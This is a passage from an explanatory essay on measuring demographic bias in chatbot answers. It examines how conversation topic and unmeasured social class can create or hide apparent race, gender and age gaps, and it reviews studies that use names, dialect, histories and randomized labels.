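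Models were more likely to tell users that they qualified for benefits after conversations about job searches or writing emails, and less likely to after conversations about luxuries. The background section suggested that large sums in a chat about expensive hotels might simply pull the next number upward. That could explain the salary answers but not the benefits answers, which are yes or no. A model that treated the user as well off would produce both results, but so would one in which talk of luxury merely made the words "you are eligible for assistance" less likely.

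Other topics had effects that are hard to explain as judgements about the user, and the researchers admit that some have no intuitive explanation. Conversations about pets made models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor and to give conservative answers to political questions. Mentioning *The Handmaid's Tale* or *1984* made the political answers more liberal. Conversations about abortion led to more favourable legal answers from Gemma and less favourable ones from Qwen.

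Topic was less important in some cases in PRISM, which has only 22 topics plus a group of conversations that fit none of them. For Qwen's salary recommendations, the concreteness of the language had a larger average weight ($76) than topic ($18). For Qwen's political answers, every topic had a weight of zero. Neither the user's messages nor the chatbot's replies were consistently more important, so part of a history's influence comes from text that the user didn't write.

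The sizes of the weights are also hard to compare. The researchers say they put all the features on a common scale, so that each weight shows the effect of a typical change in that feature, but this can't be right for topics. In the Community Alignment Dataset, the largest topic weight for Gemma's salaries was about $4,600, and no topic covered more than 233 of the 26,521 conversations. On a common scale, a weight that large for such a rare topic would mean that the topic raised the salary by nearly $50,000, far more than the largest difference between any two histories. More likely, the topic weight shows the full effect of having the topic, while the weight for concreteness shows only the effect of a moderate change, so comparing the two makes topic look more important than it is. A rare topic can also have a large weight and still account for little of the variation across users.

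### Same topic, different topic

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of PRISM users who either did or did not belong to the same demographic group, and who either did or did not discuss the same topic. They then calculated how far apart the answers were on average. These are the differences in Gemma's salary recommendations, averaged over all the demographic characteristics:

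| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $184 or $173 to the difference between two people, while a change of group adds $14 or $3. People with different topics were also further apart for the other two models and in all five areas.

The average salary gap between two groups can be much larger than the $14 increase in the table. Two people in the same group differ by about $1,500 on average, in either direction. If one group gets $360 more on average, the difference widens for some pairs and narrows for others, and these changes largely cancel out. If salaries roughly follow a bell curve, a $360 gap would raise the average difference from $1,494 to only about $1,522. The small increases in the table are therefore compatible with the group gaps that both teams found. Topic has a larger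 effect by the same measure, so it still ranks above group membership.

The table also shows that topic doesn't explain all of the variation, since two people from the same group who discuss the same topic still get salaries $1,494 apart. Some of this difference may come from finer distinctions in subject or framing, because PRISM's topics are broad, and some may come from wording or the earlier chatbot's replies.

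### Whether topic explains the demographic gaps

Topic can explain a gap between groups only if the groups discuss different topics, which they do to some extent in PRISM. Younger people talked more about looking for work. That topic is associated with lower salary recommendations, which may be why younger people got slightly lower recommendations in this study. Women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and also got more liberal political answers.

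The researchers ran their regressions with and without topic. Adding topic reduced the weight of the demographic characteristics by 14.42% on average, which they take as confirmation that topic acts as a proxy for demographics.

The figure only weakly supports that conclusion. It is an average across 30 combinations of dataset, area and model, with results ranging from a fall of around 40% to a rise of 12%. The average fall was a little over 20% in the Community Alignment Dataset and only about 7% in PRISM. If demographics lose weight because groups choose different topics, the fall should be larger in PRISM, where people chose their own topics. In the Community Alignment Dataset, participants received most of their opening prompts at random, so their backgrounds should have had little to do with the topic.

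The larger fall could have other causes. The Community Alignment Dataset has 560 topics, so topic can explain much more of the variation there, including chance differences between groups that the regression would otherwise attribute to demographics. Adding hundreds of features also changes how strongly ElasticNet shrinks all the weights. PRISM's 22 broad topics may miss real differences in what groups discuss, which would make the fall there too small. The 14% therefore can't be read as the share of the demographic gaps that topic causes.

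Even taken at face value, it leaves about 86% of the demographic weight in place. Simple features such as message length or politeness can't easily explain the rest, because both versions of the regression included them. The rest could come from country, finer differences in subject, or class.

### Whether the topics stand for class

Luxury travel, tight budgets and job searches look like signs of class. Travel was also a typical topic for the upper group in the survey by Bassignana and colleagues. But the data can't show whether the models respond to class, or whether the gaps by race or age are partly class gaps, because neither dataset measures SES. PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset both record education but not income.

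The strongest topic results also come from the dataset where topic is least informative about the person. Participants received a preset opening prompt in 19,981 of the 26,521 conversations, or about three quarters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) explains that Llama 3.3 70B wrote the candidate prompts, with instructions to make them diverse and very specific. The researchers had the model add details to prompts that were too vague, and one of their examples was a company culture statement for "a luxury hair salon chain". A participant given a prompt like that would have a conversation about luxury regardless of their income.

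The random prompts weaken the case that the models detected their users' class, but they strengthen the case that topic itself changes the answers. If people had chosen to discuss luxury travel, the higher salaries might have been a response to something else about them, such as their vocabulary. Random assignment largely rules this out, since rich and poor participants were equally likely to get the luxury travel prompts. Participants wrote the later messages themselves, but on a subject someone else had chosen. A poor person with a luxury travel prompt should therefore get much the same increase as a rich one. Outside the study, richer people probably choose the subject more often and so get the increase more often, though nobody has measured how much more often.

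Education is the closest thing to a direct test, and it doesn't support a large class effect. In PRISM, people with more education talked about travel more. If that were enough to create a substantial gap in advice, there should be clear differences by education, but the differences by education were among the smallest in the study. However, education is only one part of class, and both samples make differences by education hard to find. Kirk and colleagues note that PRISM's participants are disproportionately educated, and Zhang and colleagues found education the hardest characteristic to balance. Of the American participants in the Community Alignment Dataset, 77% had graduated from post-secondary education and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school.

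## How unmeasured class can look like a race or gender effect

Without data on users' class, nobody can tell how much of a racial or gender gap in chatbots' answers is due to class. We can still calculate how large a gap an unmeasured class difference could produce. The calculation is simple and applies to any study that compares groups without measuring class. Interpreting the result is harder, because the interpretation depends on why the groups differ in class.

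### The paths from group to answer

A diagram of the problem has four boxes, labelled group, class, conversation and answer. "Group" is the characteristic being compared, such as race or gender. An arrow runs from class to conversation, because people with more money are more likely to ask about hotels and less likely to ask about debt. Another arrow runs directly from group to conversation and stands for everything else that makes the groups' conversations differ, such as dialect, country and religion. A last arrow runs from conversation to answer.

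The diagram has no arrow directly from group or class to answer because, in tests like those by Kearney and colleagues, the model receives only text. A user's race or income can therefore affect the answer only by changing what the conversation contains. A line without an arrowhead connects group and class because they can be correlated for several reasons.

A model's answers can differ between race or gender groups for two reasons. Group membership can affect what users write in their conversations, which then affects the answers they get, or it can affect their class, which in turn affects what they write. A researcher who has data only on groups and answers sees the combined effect.

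### What a comparison without class measures

Suppose the recommended salary depends on group and class in the simplest possible way:

salary = a + b × (1 if in group A, 0 if in group B) + c × (1 if lower-class, 0 if higher-class) + e

Here a is the average salary for a higher-class user in group B. The number b is the difference that belonging to group A makes among users of the same class, and c is the difference that being lower-class makes within either group. Everything else about the conversation goes into e, which we assume averages zero for every combination of group and class. If a share p_A of group A and a share p_B of group B are lower-class, the groups' average salaries are:

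group A: a + b + c × p_A

group B: a + c × p_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the raw gap:

gap = b + c × (p_A − p_B) = b + cd

Here, d is the difference between the groups' lower-class shares. Statisticians call cd the omitted-variable bias because it comes from leaving class out of the comparison. It is zero if rich and poor users get the same answers (c = 0) or if the groups have the same class mix (d = 0). Collecting more conversations does not remove the bias, because it only makes the estimate of b + cd more precise.

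For example, suppose that 60% of users in group A and 30% of users in group B are lower-class. Lower-class histories draw salary recommendations $1,000 lower than higher-class ones, and group itself has no effect. These would be the average recommendations:

| | Lower-class users | Higher-class users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $79,000 | $80,000 | $79,400 |
| Group B | $79,000 | $80,000 | $79,700 |

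The raw gap between the groups is $300, even though users of the same class get the same recommendation in both. With enough conversations, this gap would be highly statistically significant, and a researcher without data on class might conclude that the model recommends lower salaries because it has inferred the users' race.

The largest salary gap by gender or ethnicity that Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400. For class alone to produce that gap, it would have to change the recommended salary by about $1,350 if the groups' lower-class shares differed by 30 percentage points, or by about $4,000 if they differed by 10. An effect of $4,000 seems unlikely given how small the gaps between education levels were in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. But nobody has measured the effect of class or the difference in class shares for these conversations.

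### Why a poor measure of class leaves most of the gap

Asking participants about their class and comparing only users of the same class may seem to solve the problem. It does if the answers are accurate. Suppose instead that the researcher records the wrong class for a random 20% of users in the example. For every 100 users in each group, the records would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Remaining gap |
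|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as lower-class | 56 users, 48 of them lower-class | 38 users, 24 of them lower-class | $226 |
| Recorded as higher-class | 44 users, 12 of them lower-class | 62 users, 6 of them lower-class | $176 |

Among users recorded as lower-class, the record is right for 48 of 56 in group A (86%) but only 24 of 38 in group B (63%). Multiplying the difference by $1,000 gives the remaining gap of $226. The researcher believes these users are all the same class, so the whole gap looks like an effect of group.

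If the groups are the same size, a regression that adjusts for recorded class would combine the two gaps into one of about $199. A measure that is right for 80% of people thus removes only about a third of the original $300 gap. Even if the measure were wrong for only 10% of people, gaps of $137 and $97 would remain.

Errors in measuring class are often not random, which can make the confounding worse. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues, 2018) reviews how American health researchers have tried to separate race from class. It notes that white Americans have far more wealth than members of racial minorities with the same income. Matching people on income therefore leaves a class difference between the racial groups, and researchers may mistake its effects for effects of race. The same could happen in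 a study of chatbots if white users had more savings than Black users on the same salary and so asked more often about investments.

Broad income categories have a similar effect. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues note that the National Health Interview Survey put everyone with an income of $75,000 or more into one category, and that the General Social Survey did the same for incomes of $25,000 or more. A teacher and a surgeon could both fall into the top category. Years of schooling are also an uneven measure, because many Black and Latino children in the United States receive a worse education than white children with the same number of years in school.

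The choice of class measure can determine whether a study finds a racial gap. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe an analysis of women in California who had recently given birth. The size and statistical significance of the racial gap in a given health outcome depended on whether the researchers adjusted for income or education, and on how they divided that measure into categories. A racial gap in chatbots' answers that survives adjustment for education is therefore weak evidence that class plays no part.

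### How class can hide a gap

The class term can also cancel out a real effect of group. Suppose a model recommends $300 less to users in group A than to users of the same class in group B. Suppose also that only 30% of group A is lower-class, compared with 60% of group B, perhaps because the researcher recruited group A mainly at a university.

| | Lower-class users | Higher-class users | All users |
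|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $78,700 | $79,700 | $79,400 |
| Group B | $79,000 | $80,000 | $79,400 |

Everyone in group A gets $300 less than they would in group B, but the overall averages are identical, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report that the model treats the groups equally. If the class difference were slightly larger, group A would appear to be favoured.

Measuring class might not shrink the gaps that researchers have found. Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B recommended higher salaries to women than to men. If the women in PRISM were better off than the men on average, class may account for some or all of this gap. If they were worse off, and if lower-class histories lead to lower recommendations, the gap between women and men of the same class would be larger than the published gap.

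The direction of a class effect may also depend on the question. A history that suggests poverty might lower a salary recommendation but raise the chance of a "yes" when the user asks whether they qualify for a benefit. A class difference between two groups would then favor the richer group on salary and the poorer group on benefits. This could be one reason no group did consistently better or worse across the benchmark, though different responses to race or topic could have the same result.

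The formula is also correct only if class has the same effect in both groups, which may not be the case. In the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, low education reduced Claude 3 Opus's accuracy far more for an Iranian user than for an American one. Suppose being lower-class lowers the recommendation by $1,000 for users in group A but has no effect in group B, and higher-class users in both groups get the same recommendation. The gap between groups is then $1,000 among lower-class users and zero among higher-class users. The class-adjusted average gap would be $600 using group A's class mix and $300 using group B's, so a single "effect of group" would depend on an arbitrary choice of class mix. Reporting the gap separately for each class avoids this problem.

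### Whether class is really a confounder

So far, "confounder" has loosely meant a variable related to both the group and the answer. Researchers who study causes usually define it more strictly. In *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, Ho (2025) defines a typical confounder as a variable that causes both the exposure (here, the group) and the outcome (here, the answer). Ho advises researchers to adjust for confounders but generally not for mediators or colliders (a collider is a variable that two others both affect).

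In this stricter sense, an adult's class does not confound a comparison by race or gender, because it does not change their race or gender. If anything, race and gender affect class, since discrimination in schools, hiring or lending can lower a group's incomes. Class is then a mediator. Age also affects class, since people tend to gain savings and seniority as they get older.

Whether class confounds or mediates a race effect may depend on when researchers measure it. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues explain that class at birth may be a confounder, because earlier history may have shaped both a family's racial classification and its wealth before the child was born. Class in adulthood is more clearly a mediator. Adjusting for the parents' class and adjusting for the user's present income are therefore different analyses, even if researchers describe both as "controlling for class".

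If class is a mediator, the raw gap is the total effect of group, and adjusting for class leaves only the direct effect, the part that does not pass through class. VanderWeele (2016) describes a common way to calculate these effects, which is to run one regression without the mediator and another with it. The coefficient for group in the second regression is the direct effect, and the first coefficient minus the second is the indirect effect. In the example with the $300 gap, the coefficient is −$300 without class and zero with it, so the indirect effect is −$300.

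That is also the value of cd. The $300 is a bias if class is a confounder and a real effect if class is a mediator. To tell which it is, the researcher has to know why the groups differ in class, which can't be learned from the conversations and answers alone. The figure can be called an indirect effect only if, in addition, nothing unmeasured influences both class and the answer. Country could easily violate this condition, because people in poorer countries have lower incomes on average and may also ask about different things.

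Kearney and colleagues generally adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, but dropped any of these that had an established real-world relationship with the characteristic they were studying, rather than just a chance correlation in the dataset. By the same reasoning, leaving class out of a comparison by ethnicity is defensible, since the two are related outside PRISM. The resulting gap then includes any part of the difference that comes from class, so it doesn't show that the models responded to ethnicity itself. The researchers also didn't always follow this rule. They adjusted for ethnicity when comparing people by education, although the two are clearly related in the real world.

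Class may also be correlated with race or gender only because of how a study recruited its participants. In that case, the class difference is an artifact of the sample and is not evidence about the effect of race or gender. Adjusting for class estimates the gap the study would have found if both groups had the same class mix. But recruitment often exaggerates a class difference that also exists in the population. Suppose that lower-class users make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B in the sample, but 45% and 35% in the population. If class changes the outcome by $1,000 and group has no other effect, the average gap between the groups is $300 in the sample, $100 in the population and zero among people of the same class. All three figures are correct, but $100 is the gap that users actually experience.

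### How selection into chatbot use creates a link

Class and group can be correlated among chatbot users even if they are unrelated in the population. Suppose that half of each group is lower-class. In group A, 70% of people use chatbots, whatever their class. In group B, 50% of higher-class people use them but only 20% of lower-class people do. Half of the users in group A are then lower-class, compared with two in seven (29%) in group B. If lower-class histories again lead to salary figures $1,000 lower, the figures for group A's users are about $214 lower on average, even though group has no effect and neither group is poorer.

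Chatbot use is a collider in this example, because both group and class affect it. A study of chatbot conversations includes only chatbot users, which can have the same effect as adjusting for a collider. This selection creates a link between group and class when class changes the rate of use by a different proportion in each group. Suppose half of each group is lower-class. If 60% of higher-class people and 30% of lower-class people in group A used chatbots, and 40% and 20% in group B, there would be no link, because a third of the users in both groups would be lower-class.

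The users in group A are poorer than those in group B and get lower recommendations, but the link between group and recommendation does not hold for the groups as a whole. A company should count this gap when measuring how it treats its own customers, but a researcher should exclude it when estimating how the model would treat the public.

The choice of chatbot can add to the problem, since Claude's American users tend to live in richer households than Meta AI's. If a researcher collected one group's conversations mostly from Claude and the other's mostly from Meta AI, the groups would differ in class from the start.

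Adjusting for class can also create a false link. Suppose employers discriminate against group A, so its members need more schooling than members of group B to get the same well-paid jobs. Among high earners, group A then has more schooling on average. If schooling affects how people write to a chatbot, the model may answer the two groups of high earners differently. A researcher who compared only high earners would report this as an effect of group, although much of it comes from schooling. Adjusting for schooling as well would help here, but another unmeasured trait could cause the same problem.

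### Whether race can be separated from class at all

The calculations so far compare people of different races and the same class. Some philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists doubt that such a comparison captures the effect of race. They disagree partly about what race is. The "thin" view is that race consists only of appearance and ancestry, so class is separate from race but may be a consequence of it. The "thick" view is that race also includes the social position that goes with appearance and ancestry. Class is then part of race, and holding it fixed removes part of what the researcher set out to study.

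The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compared race to a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and class. An experiment can measure the effect of one element by changing it and leaving the others alone, for example by putting a different name on a CV. That effect may differ from the effect of race as a whole. A chatbot study using this approach would test separately how a model responds to a user's dialect, name and signs of wealth.

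Studies of how decision-makers respond to someone's perceived race often adjust for socioeconomic status to isolate the effect of race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see two ways to justify this adjustment. Researchers may assume that people who perceive someone as Black form no beliefs about that person's class, which is implausible, since experiments have found that typically Black names trigger such beliefs. Or researchers may accept that beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, but remove the effect of those beliefs anyway because they think people of the same class deserve the same treatment.

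Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object only to leaving that second reason unstated, because it is a view about fairness and not a technical requirement. They illustrate the problem with an anthropologist who studies a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and speaks, either with or without a pointed hat. People who see the hat see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The hat therefore changes what action people see, not just who they think is performing it.

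Their argument applies most directly to tests in which the model receives a name or a stated race and may guess other traits, such as class. Arzaghi and colleagues found that older models associated some demographic groups with wealth or poverty, so a model that learns only a user's race might also treat the user as poorer. Real histories can contain signs of class, such as earlier questions about rent or hotels, so the model doesn't have to guess it from race. Tests that add a stated race to a prompt can therefore give different results from tests that use real conversations, even if the model has no prejudice about race or class.

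A related objection is that causal models do not work if one variable is part of another. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) call this the modularity problem in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. In a standard causal model, it must be possible to change one variable without directly changing the others. But a crimson object cannot turn blue and stay crimson. Similarly, if class is part of race, a person's race cannot be changed without changing something about their class. An arrow from race to class would then be as misleading as an arrow from red to crimson.

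Mossé and colleagues reply that race and its parts belong in separate models, at different levels of detail. They use the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model would list crimson, scarlet and other shades, while a simpler one would contain only "red" and "blue". The simpler model is a good summary as long as every shade of red makes the bird peck and no shade of blue does, a condition they call causal consistency. Race can likewise summarize appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and other things, and it can count as a cause if changes in those parts have similar enough effects.

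This gives us a useful test for chatbots. In the example with the $300 gap, signs of class change the recommended salary by $1,000, and no other sign of group changes it. Saying that the model responds to race would be misleading, just as it would be misleading to say that a bird responds to red if it pecks at crimson and ignores scarlet. If names, dialect and signs of class all changed the answer by similar amounts, "race" would be a better summary. Mossé and colleagues regard the choice between these descriptions as largely empirical, though people still have to decide how much inconsistency to accept and which comparisons matter for discrimination.

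A more practical obstacle is a lack of comparable people. Comparing groups within a class requires members of both groups in that class, a condition called positivity. If only five of the 500 users in group A are upper-class, the upper-class comparison rests on those five, who may be unusual in other ways. If there are none, a regression will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the pattern in other classes also holds in the upper class. Mossé and colleagues mention the worry that race and class are so closely related that few comparable people exist. The overlap between race and region in PRISM creates the same difficulty.

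Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe a study of two neighbouring areas of southwest Baltimore where Black and white residents had similar incomes and rates of high-school graduation. Each group made up at least 35% of residents, and both had similarly poor health. But the white residents were not typical of white Americans, and other research has found the largest racial gaps in health among people with high incomes. The Baltimore result therefore provides little evidence about racial gaps in health at the top of the income scale.

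Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that comparing racial groups within the same class measures something different from comparing typical members of each group, but argues that both can measure causal effects of race. Membership of a racial group depends on actual or presumed descent, which stays the same when someone's neighbourhood or income changes. A wealthy person from a mostly poor group may be atypical but still belongs to it. Researchers can therefore pair either race with any class and choose which combinations to compare.

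Leavitt's all-else-equal effect compares people who are alike in everything but race. The within-race effect compares racial groups that each keep their own mix of other characteristics. Mixed effects hold some characteristics fixed and let others vary. In the notation above, the all-else-equal effect is b and the within-race effect is b + cd, with the shares set to those of the population the researcher chooses.

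A reanalysis of an experiment on political campaigns shows how much the choice can matter. Hispanic adults in the United States rated an imaginary candidate, described as either white or Latino, after hearing a speech. In the versions with some Spanish, the candidate had either an American or a native accent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
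|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 |

With accent held fixed, the candidate's ethnicity had almost no effect on ratings (−0.01). But among real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish, 96% of white candidates had an American accent and 83% of Hispanic candidates had a native accent. When Leavitt weighted the ratings by these shares, the Latino candidate scored 0.10 higher, which was statistically significant. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates as those candidates actually are. The ratings also support the description that someone who thinks of accent as separate from ethnicity would give, that these voters prefer a native accent.

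Leavitt also argues that a characteristic associated with race "is never a confounder". In this view, confounding occurs when different decision-makers receive different cases. If prosecutors in heavily policed areas received more files on Black suspects and were also stricter, a racial gap in decisions could come from the prosecutors instead of the files. Studies such as the one by Kearney and colleagues avoid this problem because they give every history to the same model. Their raw gaps can therefore be sound estimates of how the model's responses differ between the groups' sampled histories. But such a gap is not evidence that the model noticed race and responded to it.

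This seems the most useful way to settle the argument over the word "confounder", at least for chatbots. Whatever we call class, a racial gap measured without class data is an estimate of b + cd. It can show that one group gets worse answers, but not why. A study that measures class well can also report b, and readers who disagree about what race is can use whichever figure fits their question.

### Why a response to class can still harm a group

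A model that responds only to class can still disadvantage one racial group more than another. In the first example, 60% of users in group A get a recommendation that is $1,000 lower, compared with 30% in group B. The average gap between the groups is only $300 because the averages include users whose recommendations were not lowered. If people ask employers for the salary that the chatbot suggests, group A may end up with lower pay on average, whether or not the model inferred race.

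The harm can also build on earlier discrimination. Suppose group A is poorer because employers treated its members unfairly in the past. Its members then talk to the chatbot more about debt and job searches, receive lower salary recommendations and may ask for less pay in their next job. Similarly, according to a 2020 essay in Phenomenal World, the experts behind a National Academy of Sciences report accepted that racial disparities in policing were due to race in a broad sense, even where something else was the immediate cause of an officer's decision.

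Mossé and colleagues make this broader sense more precise by distinguishing two questions. The first is whether a person would have been treated better if their race had been different. The second is whether they would have been treated better if race itself had a different social meaning, for example if belonging to group A did not make poverty more likely. In the salary example, the answer to the second question is yes for group A as a whole, because its average would rise by $300 if its class mix matched group B's. The answer to the first depends on whether the imagined change of race would also change the person's class, which is the point on which the thin and thick views disagree.

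Leavitt explains that the US Institute of Medicine defined racial disparities in health care as differences that do not come from patients' needs, preferences or access to care. Researchers who apply this definition adjust for patients' health but not for class, so a racial gap that arises through class still counts as a disparity. The salary questions in the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark could be treated the same way. They already fix the job, city, education and experience, which are good reasons for pay to differ. A user's earlier chat about a cheap holiday is not a good reason, so the $300 difference would count as a disparity.

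Some differences between groups that arise through class are harmless. If users in group A mention a tight budget more often, and so get cheaper hotel suggestions, the average price will differ between groups even though each user gets useful advice. Researchers who see only the gap between groups cannot tell this case from one in which the model recommends lower salaries to group A without being asked to.

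The cause of a gap also affects who else is disadvantaged. In the first example, lower-class users in group B get the same low recommendation as lower-class users in group A. If a company noticed only the racial gap and added $300 to every recommendation for group A, the group averages would match. But lower-class users in group B would still get recommendations $1,000 lower than higher-class users in their group, and now $300 lower than lower-class users in group A.

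## Study designs that separate class from race, gender and age

To compare a model's answers across groups, a researcher has to choose how to indicate the user's group in the input. Many studies use a single cue, such as a name, and attribute any change in the answers to the group. This works only if the cue signals nothing else that affects the answers. Social scientists have argued about this for two decades, because the names in their own experiments seem to signal class as well as race.

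### What a name signals

In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published one of the best-known experiments on hiring discrimination. They answered job advertisements with 4,870 invented résumés, half with typically white names such as Emily and Greg and half with typically Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Employers called back about 8% of the résumés, and the rate was about three percentage points higher for white names than for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

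But an employer who reads "Latoya" may assume the applicant comes from a poor family and reject her for that reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this objection using the applicants' addresses, which they had also assigned at random. If Black names mainly suggested poverty, a good address should have helped Black applicants more than white ones. It helped both groups equally. The callback rate was about half a percentage point higher when the share of college-educated residents in the postcode was ten points higher.

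This reply is weaker than it looks. The estimated extra benefit of a good address for Black applicants was close to zero, but its standard error was almost as large as the whole effect of the address. The data are therefore compatible with a good address helping Black applicants more than twice as much as white applicants, or not helping them at all.

A later experiment by Deming and colleagues, with 10,484 résumés, found no advantage for white names. *Greg vs. Jamal* (Simonsohn, 2016) suggests that class may be the reason. The later experiment used Black names such as Malik and Darius, while the original used names such as Leroy and Jamal. Simonsohn showed 202 people pairs of old and new names, and they tended to see the new ones as higher in status. Another 201 people found the new names somewhat less distinctively Black, though still far more so than the control names. Simonsohn tentatively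 concludes that discrimination by class explains the original result as well as discrimination by race does. Because of a programming error, Deming and colleagues also could not tell Black applicants from Hispanic ones, so a preference for Hispanic applicants could have hidden a penalty for Black ones.

Larger surveys confirm that Americans infer class from names. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. Respondents generally thought people with white and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. One of the surveys also stated the person's education. Respondents still placed Black names in a lower class than white names when both people had a high-school diploma or both had a state university degree.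 An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

Researchers could instead look for Black and white names that suggest the same class, but Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to recognize a name as Black if it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are. If a racial gap shrinks after a researcher switches to such names, the reason could be that the names no longer suggest poverty or that they no longer suggest race.

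Language models also infer class from names, but some do so much more than others. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked four models and ten volunteers what 30 names suggested. The models and the volunteers always recognized the intended race. The volunteers read Black names as lower in status in 56% of their ratings. One model did so in 93% of its ratings, and another, Qwen, never did. No volunteer or model read a white name as lower in status. Ten volunteers are too few for a precise figure, but the variation between models is also a problem, because the same names can be a strong class cue for one model and none for another.

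A model may associate a name with low status without using that association in a decision. When Morla and colleagues had models score job applicants, those with white men's names scored lowest in all four comparisons where the groups differed by a statistically reliable amount, though the highest and lowest groups were less than three points apart on a 100-point scale. The lower perceived status of Black names evidently did not give them the lowest scores in those tests.

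*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate surnames with status also favor high-status surnames in decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some strongly linked to the country's elite. Eight models had to divide 100 points among outcomes of higher and lower status, such as more and less prestigious universities. They gave the high-status outcomes 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. For five models, any effect of an elite surname on the score was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three gave less precise or borderline results, with no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

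Abdullah X also included rare surnames with no particular status, to check that the models weren't just associating unusual names with high status. This control would be useful in any study of names. But every applicant's file contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a chatbot user's question may contain much less, so a surname might influence the response more.

### Different cues, different conclusions

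*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares first names with explicit statements, dialect and real conversation histories as signals that a user is Black or white. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using medical, legal and salary questions adapted from the Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark. For dialect, they rewrote each question in African American English and compared it with the original in standard English. They also used the other three cues to signal gender.

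Three models and three kinds of question gave nine combinations. In eight of them, one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender gaps also reversed this way in eight of the nine. A researcher using a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of the gaps were small, so a reversal could be only a shift from just above zero to just below it. But published claims about which group a model favours are often based on gaps of that size.

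The kind of cue also mattered more than the race it signalled. The researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue. These changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between the Black and white versions of the same cue, but only about 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

One possible reason is that models recognize race from some cues much more easily than from others. When the researchers asked the models to state the user's race, these were the shares of Black users they identified:

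| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three name lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Conversation history | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo 2 recognized 65% of explicit statements of race and classified nearly all other users as white. It never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers. A model may encode information about a user that is not stated in its output, so the 2% figure does not prove that histories contain no trace of race. But the figure makes it harder to attribute a racial gap after real conversations to a model's inferences about race.

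Weeber and colleagues found similar disagreement with six cues and seven models. Four of the cues were a name or a stated identity, placed either in the system prompt, where a company normally puts its instructions, or in the user's message. The other two were real conversations from PRISM and conversations written by language models. They tested each cue on eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and race), so each could produce up to 24 significant differences between groups. A stated identity in the user's message produced 20, real conversations produced 9 and a name in the system prompt produced 1. Only two of the nine differences found with real conversations had exactly the same pattern with any other cue.

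Some of the disagreements are large enough to matter to users. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older people, but only when the prompt stated their age. A study that instead used people's own chats would therefore miss this difference in how the models treat older job seekers.

The results for real conversations need particular caution because Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group. Their statistical tests treated every answer as separate evidence, although thousands of answers followed the same five conversations. If two of the five Hispanic users happened to be planning expensive holidays, the tests could show a highly significant "Hispanic" effect that would disappear with five other people.

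To separate class from race, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed, or at least measure both. Comparing several cues isn't enough, since names, dialects and histories may each signal both.

### Keeping people's words and randomizing the label

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, combined real prompts with random labels. They wanted to know why GPT-5.2 advised men to put more of their savings into shares than women. It might have been responding to the user's gender, or men and women might have been asking for different things. The experiment worked as follows:

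1. A sample of 1,000 American adults each wrote three prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The researchers kept the prompts of 952 people.
2. They set aside prompts that revealed the writer's gender, for instance by mentioning being a wife or mother. This left 83% of the prompts.
3. They simulated the financial lives of 1,000 people from the age of 22. For each year of a simulated life, they picked a prompt at random from those written by real people of similar age, income and employment status. They replaced any ages, incomes and savings in the text with those of the simulated person.
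4. They added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the beginning, at random, whoever had written the prompt.
5. GPT-5.2 gave its advice, and a second model converted it into amounts to spend, save and invest.

A prompt by a woman could therefore reach the model labelled as a man's, and the other way round. The researchers then fitted this equation:

change in share = β₁ × (1 if a woman wrote the prompt) + β₂ × (1 if the label says "woman") + cell + e

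The outcome is the change that year in the share of savings held in diversified share funds. The cell term is an average for people of similar age, income and employment status, which ensures that the equation compares like with like. Relative to a man's prompt with a male label, the estimated differences in percentage points were:

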